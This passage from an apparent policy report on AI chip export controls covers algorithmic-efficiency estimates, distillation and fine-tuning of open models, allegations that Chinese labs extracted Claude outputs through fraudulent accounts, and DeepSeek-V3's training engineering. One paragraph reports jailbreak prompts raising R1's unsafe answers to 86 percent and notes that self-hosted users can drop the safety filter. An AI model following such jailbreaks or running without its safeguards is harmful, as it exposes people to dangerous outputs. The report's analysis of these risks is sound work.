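Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much training compute a newer and an older method need to reach the same performance. If the new method takes 10²² FLOP and the old one took 3 × 10²², the gain is threefold. A developer can also keep its compute constant and use the gain to train a better model, as if it had three times as many chips. "Effective compute" is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

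In an early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, fell over time. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found a 44-fold reduction. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a later, faster estimate for vision by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of about 2.5-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 1.8 to 6.

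These results depend on the performance level the researchers choose. An early model can reach an easy level with a little extra compute, so better methods appear to save little, but it might need an impractical amount to reach a hard level, which makes the saving look very large. Hernandez and Brown thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work that first made a capability possible. That omission doesn't matter for export controls, because the question there is what happens after someone has reached the capability.

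Rates for subfields other than vision are harder to find. Epoch AI's model for forecasting general AI systems starts from the vision rate and adjusts it, because progress in other areas may be faster or slower. Anyone estimating a rate for protein modeling or robotics has to adapt one from another subfield in much the same way.

### Three estimates for language models

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 and began with the scaling law that Hoffmann's team at DeepMind had published:

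L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with effective values that grow exponentially, then fitted the growth rates to the published results. They found that the compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the whole period.

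That central figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the estimates, uses updated data and gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The method also assumes that all laboratories are equally good at any given date, which is false. The review, which Ho wrote himself, cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

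Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Any one benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then related capability to training compute:

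capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share methods and differ mainly in size. The estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

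This estimate is based on only 12 Llama models, and the results differ across the three model families. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one. When statistical error is also included, the plausible range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach that score, and measured how quickly this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across the scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each score was about 60-fold.

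The individual results ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and some of the steepest declines clearly don't reflect algorithmic progress. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute. As Scher notes, the gap arose because xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute, not because algorithms became ten times better in a week. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result depended largely on two such models. Scher removed both, and the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

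A comparison of two Alibaba models gives some support to a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall roughly 40-fold a year. This is only one pair, though, and Scher picked two models that were unusually efficient for their time.

He estimated that, overall, the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 200-fold. He also forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That Chinese model used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a data center at the limit can perform in 90 days. The critic of his method predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, still a 13-fold reduction in a year. A data center at the limit could perform either amount in less than two weeks.

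### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly anyone can repeat an existing result with less compute. The two earlier estimates concern developers' methods more generally, and the sixfold figure tracks the developers with the most capable models. Catching up can be faster than leading because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models in 2025, while Scher kept them because later developers will normally have existing models to help them. Scher's choice is better for judging whether a limit can block a capability, as long as the follower has access to a stronger model.

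The estimates also leave out different parts of the compute. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later ones include some of the benefit from post-training, the tuning that follows, but little of its compute. Many recent models also reason at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Scher's method counts this gain as a reduction in the compute needed, even though the models use more compute for every answer. That extra compute still matters to a company under the November 2026 rule, because the limit counts chips used for inference as well as for training.

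Recent models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, because developers train for the tests or because the questions appear in the training text. That would make any estimate of how fast the compute requirement falls too high if it is based on benchmark scores.

Several sources give a figure near threefold or fourfold, but their agreement is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of them: the 2024 estimate, a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study of prices. The 2024 estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, while the price study measures how much cheaper running such a model has become, after allowing for cheaper hardware. A developer can improve either without improving the other.

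Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers gained more from filtering their text and writing new text for the tasks they cared about than from better algorithms. He sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, such as a new attention method from DeepSeek.

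In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much newer text and newer model designs reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. They picked one public model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed 12-fold compared with the text from 2019, and the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold compared with the design from 2019. Using both reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is far less than the 44-fold total from multiplying the two gains.

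Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because these models need more text than strict filtering leaves. The supply of web text is also finite. But other developers can easily obtain the gains they measured, because every text collection in the experiment is public, so even a company that cannot buy advanced chips can download the same text.

In a review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He added that he held this estimate loosely.

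### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 and 2025 estimates both assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every budget. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested a scaling law whose exponents change over time, and found that this made almost no difference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models themselves and found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that the proportion saved does vary with the budget.

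The researchers' first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They replaced the components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the compute. All the improvements tested, including the move to Transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

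They then trained each network in a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and measured how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, the remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for modern Transformers. A Transformer with older components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, at −0.089. With these exponents, the Transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. In the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

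The researchers extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and from the work of Hoffmann's team, which corrected the balance between model size and training text. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only about 20-fold.

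The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the curve to about 100,000 times that compute. When they varied the gap between the exponents by a quarter, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and another version of the check gave a far wider range. The direction of the finding is more reliable than its size, because the Transformer's advantage was already growing within the experiments.

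If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas with more and more compute, and developers with small budgets gained much less from it. A company at the November 2026 limit could use 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about 180 times the compute at which the researchers calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so it would not be one of those small developers.

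Scale dependence also makes past rates a poor guide to the future. The researchers considered a series of ever larger Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs appears to grow by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. A rate measured against an old method can therefore stay high after researchers have stopped finding new methods.

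### From 10²⁶ FLOP to the data center limit

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the Diffusion Rule. It comes within reach of a data center at the limit once efficiency has improved 43-fold, since 10²⁶ is about 43 times 2.3 × 10²⁴. The time this takes is:

years = log(43) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The table's last column applies the same formula to one server with eight H100s, which performs about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days.

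| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Years to reach the limit | Years to reach one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57-fold | 8.4 | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 5.1 | 11 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.4 | 3.0 |
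| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 0.9 | 2.0 |

The rates in the first two rows are probably too slow for this purpose because they come from small experiments that leave out post-training. The rate in the last row is probably too fast. It reflects two years in which reasoning models spread, and a 60-fold gain each year would compound to more than 200,000-fold after three years. A delay of one to three and a half years is a reasonable estimate from the remaining rows.

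The starting point matters less than the rate. If the capability first needed as much compute as Grok 4, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the wait would be a year and a half longer if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and five months longer if it falls 60-fold. How the restricted company trains can matter as much as the starting point. A data center at the limit that trains for a whole year in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which shortens the wait at the threefold rate from 3.4 years to 1.5.

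Progress could also slow. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) examined families of ordinary computer algorithms, such as sorting. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known, but the rate fell in later decades, possibly because some algorithms had already reached their theoretical limit. Neural networks may be far from any such limit, but nobody knows how far.

Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the problems for governing compute, and recommend that governments periodically revisit which technologies they control. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to lower the limit from 12 million TPP to 4 million after one year and to about 440,000 after three to keep restricting that capability. The three-year limit is equivalent to 28 H100s, or three and a half servers.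 At that level, the rule would restrict many vision, biology and robotics projects unrelated to the capability it was meant to block.

Outside language, the fall in compute needs often makes little difference because the projects are already below the limit. A typical vision model of 2021 or 2022 used about as much compute as a data center at the limit provides in three hours. The compute needed for a given vision result falls 2.5-fold a year, so the same result would take about half an hour two years later, and the limit would not affect either project.

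### Access and performance

In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two consequences of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can reach any given capability, because it takes less compute. The performance effect is that actors with a lot of compute can use the same improvements to reach capabilities that nobody had before. If methods become six times as efficient, a company with a thousand chips can do what once took six thousand, and one with a hundred thousand can do what once took six hundred thousand.

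Which effect matters more depends on whether a government wants to block a capability or keep a lead. If a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, for example when it can guide an untrained person through making a weapon, the access effect matters more. The threshold stops blocking that capability as soon as the compute needed for it falls below the threshold, however good American models are by then.

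A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the difference between them. If a leader uses 10²⁶ FLOP, a restricted company uses 2.3 × 10²⁴, and both adopt the same improvements, the leader has 43 times as much effective compute however fast methods improve. Its advantage grows if it keeps buying chips while the limit prevents the other company from adding compute.

The speed of progress still affects how large that advantage is when measured in time. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and the leader's training compute grows fivefold, the recent pace for frontier language models. The restricted company's effective compute triples in a year. The leader's grows 15-fold, so it triples in about five months, and the restricted company falls about seven months further behind each year. If efficiency instead improves 60-fold a year, the company falls only about three and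 a half months further behind. Fast progress therefore weakens a compute control even when the aim is a relative lead, but it does not remove the lead.

Scale-dependent methods would widen the gap further, because the leader gains more from each of them. Secrecy also widens it. Distillation narrows it by letting followers benefit from compute the leader has already used. The examples above leave out these three effects, so they are closer to a baseline than a forecast.

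Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that compute governance can still work as compute needs fall. Their report is about devices that would let the owner of an AI chip prove how it is being used. They expect those with the most compute to stay ahead and to use their better models for defense, so that a model of a given ability becomes less dangerous over time. Governments would then need to control only the most capable current models and could let older capabilities spread.

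This is plausible where defense can keep pace. If the best models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, a cyberattack capability loses value as the compute it needs falls. It is less convincing where the defense has to be physical or where many people must adopt it, because a better model does not by itself stockpile protective equipment. In either case, defenders have only the time between the first appearance of a capability and the point when the compute it needs falls to the limit. That is more than three years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and 11 months if it falls 60-fold a year. A threshold can still be useful if it gives defenders that time and someone uses it to prepare.

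### The compute needed to find better methods

Chip controls might also slow the discovery of efficient methods, and so slow the decline in compute needs, though the evidence is mixed. The Transformer is the most important improvement on record, and Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much compute and data as earlier researchers had. It clearly beat the LSTM even in the small runs by Gundlach's team, so a laboratory with little hardware could have recognized its value.

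Useful experiments can require very little compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final set in three days on eight of Nvidia's V100s, a chip from 2017. Based on its published speed and size, a V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, which puts it below both tiers of the 2023 rule. The largest runs by Patel and Han took 10¹⁹ FLOP each, which one H100 could complete in about seven hours. A laboratory in China could repeat either study without an export license.

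But small experiments can mislead. Kaplan's team at OpenAI based its 2020 advice on how large to make a model partly on runs that were too small, and developers followed the advice for about two years. According to a formula that Gundlach's team derived, the mistake wasted about a fifth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and almost three-quarters in a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The loss keeps growing beyond that, and small runs alone could not have shown how large it would become.

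Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work well in small models but fail in large ones. Other ideas work only in large models. Training a model to reason step by step would probably have achieved little with GPT-2 and became valuable only once models were much larger, so a laboratory that had enough compute only for small models might have tried the idea and given up on it.

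Company spending on experiments is weaker evidence. OpenAI devotes most of its research compute to work other than final training runs, but that shows how much compute its researchers can use, not how much a discovery requires. A lab with plenty of compute may test a hundred ideas at large scale when a lab with less would have tested only the five most promising.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers need scale both to benefit from the best methods and to recognize them. For export controls, this applies mainly to progress that the restricted companies would have made themselves, because they can copy a published method without repeating the experiments that found it. For example, Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models to correct earlier advice on model size, then published the new rule.

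## Building on models that others have trained

Developers who use a published method can skip the experiments behind it, but they still have to do their own training run. If the model itself is published, they can skip most of that run too. They can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training briefly on new examples. They can also have a stronger model write the examples (distillation), or let the finished model reason for longer before it answers. All three have produced large gains in mathematics for very little compute, but the gains are smaller on questions that depend on knowledge.

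### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly mathematical, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning on each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours.

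At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the seven hours of fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Alibaba reported training its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, so by the six-FLOP rule, training the original model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 350,000 times as much. A data center at the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP could do the fine-tuning in about half a minute but could not complete the original training run in 90 days.

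The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem exam for strong high school students, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

| Model | Training in long reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None (the starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
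| s1 | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, made to reason for longer | Same | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Distilled R1, 32 billion parameters | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | Reinforcement learning | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

Fine-tuning alone raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15, putting it ahead of o1-preview, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, the model gained less than eight points and stayed far behind o1-preview.

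The examples probably taught the model a way of working more than new mathematics. A grading model marked only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions correct, and training on all 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which also reports this experiment, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained model. The choice of examples mattered, because simpler ways of picking 1,000 led to much worse AIME results. The seven chip-hours also exclude the work of choosing the examples, for which Gemini had to answer every question, two Qwen models attempted them to show which were hard, and a Claude model graded the attempts.

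### Distillation from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights in the same month. According to its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems with checkable answers and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions written by an intermediate version of R1.

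The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Turning it into R1 took another 147,000 H800 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The 32-billion-parameter student made two or three passes through examples averaging about 5,400 tokens, so its fine-tuning took only roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do that in about a week.

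DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That model scored 47.0 on AIME 2024, while the distilled one scored 72.6 (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). At this size, a model learned more from a stronger model's solutions than from its own trial and error. For a developer with few chips, access to a strong model can help more than extra training compute.

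The student fell short of its teacher by 3 points on MATH-500, 7 on AIME and 9 on GPQA Diamond. The gap was widest on GPQA Diamond, which tests science, and only about 1 percent of the training examples were science and engineering questions, while three-quarters were mathematics or code. This is weak evidence that distillation passes on mainly what the examples cover, because both models were close to a perfect score on MATH-500, which left little room for a gap, and GPQA Diamond also tests recall of facts, which a small model has less capacity to store. DeepSeek reported the students' results only on mathematics, programming and GPQA Diamond, so its paper does not show how much they lost in areas such as long documents or general knowledge.

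The s1 team has since replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's and reported a better model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Since R1's weights are public, no American company controls any step of that method. DeepSeek needed about 5,000 chip-hours to create its own training examples, so a group with 16 similar chips might produce a comparable set in two weeks.

*Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) fine-tunes a distilled model with 8 billion parameters and describes this as feasible on a single GPU. At two bytes each, the model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes. The RTX 4090D, the gaming card that needs no license under the chip entry, has 24 gigabytes of memory, which leaves some room for methods that train only a small set of added parameters.

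### Longer reasoning

Muennighoff's team also tested the effect of extra inference compute. When the model tried to stop reasoning, their program blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to check its work and correct a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7, or two more problems out of 30, with about 7,300 tokens of reasoning per question. The gains leveled off at six extensions, and adding more could send the model into repetitive loops.

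Another way to use compute is to sample several answers and take the most common one. With this method, an early version of R1 rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent on AIME. But the original Qwen model could not match s1 even with 64 attempts per question. Extra inference seems to help a model use ability it already has, so it works better as a supplement to training than as a replacement.

Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so answering one question with 7,300 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 could do in half a second at peak speed. A single user would still wait more than two minutes, because the chip has to read 64 gigabytes of parameters for every token.

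Longer reasoning also does little to make up for missing knowledge, because a model can't be relied on to deduce a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), a study since updated with runs up to March 2026, supports this with tests that varied how long 14 models reasoned.

### The distillation allegations

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not open weights, and American companies sell access to those answers. In a letter to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot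 AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

Anthropic's September figures were much larger. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), the company now named at least seven Chinese labs. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and 3.4 million to Z.ai in June and July. It also alleged that Alibaba had trained three generations of its Qwen models on Claude's reasoning.

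The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, starting by the end of 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1.

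Few of the companies have answered in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. In that report, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime was later among the labs Anthropic named. China has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI development, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

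DeepSeek had addressed part of the charge in *DeepSeek-R1*. It wrote that the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the last phase of pre-training. This is little evidence about the later stages of training, in which a model learns to reason, and the accusations mostly concern those stages.

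Outsiders can verify very little, because Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses and account data that only it and its partners can inspect. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "substantial", but the company could not say precisely how large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures also don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

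The accusers also have their own interests. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has consistently favored export restrictions. American labs are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, generated early training data with several models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

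If the figures are right, the volume was more than enough for distillation. Sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples used to train DeepSeek's distilled models, and Alibaba's alleged total is nearly 190 times that number. But exchanges are a poor measure of benefit, since a single programming session can contain hundreds of them. An analysis published by Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If true, the allegations support that claim, but they do not show how much of the gain came from distillation.

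### What chip thresholds miss

Developers who fine-tune or distill a model rely on a large training run that someone else has already paid for, often in a country the controls don't restrict. Chip thresholds are meant to obstruct that kind of run. s1 used 16 H100s, which fill two servers and have a combined TPP of about 253,000, roughly 2 percent of the November 2026 limit.

The chip rules do not cover published weights, and even the withdrawn control on closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations exempted them. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from around the end of 2024, Lennart Heim says that training may take tens of thousands of chips but the result is "just a file". Anyone who obtains the file needs far fewer chips, or none, to reach the same capability. Heim was talking about theft, but legally downloading published weights has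 the same effect.

A restricted buyer therefore needs only enough compute to get from the best model it can download or query to the capability it wants. For a task like mathematics, that may not be much, because a published model already has most of the ability. When no accessible model has the necessary knowledge, the buyer may still need a big training run or a source of the missing data. The same is true for vision and robotics developers who already build on general models.

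Downloading a model also gives the user control over its safeguards. DeepSeek warns that fine-tuning can weaken the protections built into a public model. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25 percent of risky questions, and to 86 percent when testers added prompts designed to defeat its training. A separate filtering system cut the second figure to about 4 percent, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave the filter out.

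### Inference at scale

Supporters of the controls reply that a model has to run to be useful, and that running it for millions of people takes large numbers of controlled chips. Heim, for example, told ChinaTalk that when a model reasons for ten seconds instead of one, it occupies its chips ten times as long, so a country with too few might serve one million users where it could have served ten million. Its companies would then earn less, collect less data and have fewer AI agents to help with research. He thought the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory would probably hurt this kind of use more than training.

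A rough calculation supports him when there are many users. A data center at the 12 million TPP limit, running R1 at a tenth of its peak speed to allow for the memory bottleneck, would produce about a million tokens per second, or 12 million answers a day at 7,300 tokens each. A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day would need more than 80 such data centers, or about 63,000 H100s.

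By the same calculation, fifty engineers who each ask a thousand questions a day would use less than half a percent of that data center. Memory would constrain them more than speed. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, so it could run the model.

The reply therefore holds for a whole industry but not for a small group. Work that needs thousands of agents at once falls in between, because the number of agents depends directly on the chip supply.

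Companies can also buy inference from someone who has the chips. According to Infobae, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days. That is about a quarter of one percent of what the data center in the example could answer in the same time, so if the allegation is true, Moonshot was more likely collecting training data than making up for a shortage of chips.

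## AI developers working under the controls

Chinese companies have kept releasing strong language models since the controls began in October 2022. Most of what outsiders know about how they built them comes from the companies' own papers, and DeepSeek has published more detail than most. Both supporters and opponents of the controls cite its V3 model, released in December 2024.

### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

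DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. The chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 32 million, so a data center abroad that rented DeepSeek the same cluster today would be at 2.7 times the November 2026 limit.

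Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture of experts such as V3. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. Each token passes through only eight of them, plus a separate one that all tokens share. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel between chips at every such layer. Without countermeasures, this traffic would have taken about as long as the calculations.

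*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek's engineers reduced the delay. A chip could send data about four times as fast within its server as to another server, so the engineers limited each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed the slower network once per server, and the faster links inside the server passed it on to the right chips. In the worst case this halved the traffic between servers, but the model couldn't always use the eight experts that suited a token best. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek removed the restriction from its next major model and redesigned how it divides the work among chips.

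A scheduling method called DualPipe hid most of the remaining delay by running two batches of text through the model in opposite directions, so that a chip could calculate for one batch while data for the other was in transit. This required keeping a second copy of the parameters in memory. DeepSeek also set aside up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units only to move data. It avoided a common technique in which several chips share a single large multiplication, because that requires constant traffic over the links Nvidia had slowed.

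DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers and halves the traffic to the experts. The H800 adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, so the software moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 steps. In trials, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

V3's pre-training ran at about 35 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak by the six-FLOP rule, not far below the 40 percent assumed in earlier examples for H100s with full-speed links. It reached that rate partly because it used 8-bit arithmetic. The slower links took up some of DeepSeek's engineering time and some of each chip's capacity, but they did not stop it from training a leading open-weight model. That supports the conclusion BIS reached in 2023, when it dropped the link condition. V3 is weak evidence about the limits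 that replaced that condition, because it came out 14 months after the H800 became illegal to sell to China without a license.

### What the published cost leaves out

DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get $5.576 million, which news reports often gave as the cost of the model. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. Post-training was so short partly because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using outputs from a model in its R1 series. The total does not include the training of that R1-series model.

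DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. To test one design decision, the use of 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about as large as its earlier V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so the pair would have taken about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 8 percent of V3's pre-training. If final runs took the same share of research compute as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the computing for V3's whole development would have cost between $25 million and $58 million at the same rental price, excluding wages and data.

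So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final training run with a finished recipe. A newcomer without the recipe, the engineers or the chips would have to spend far more.

### Tencent and the H20

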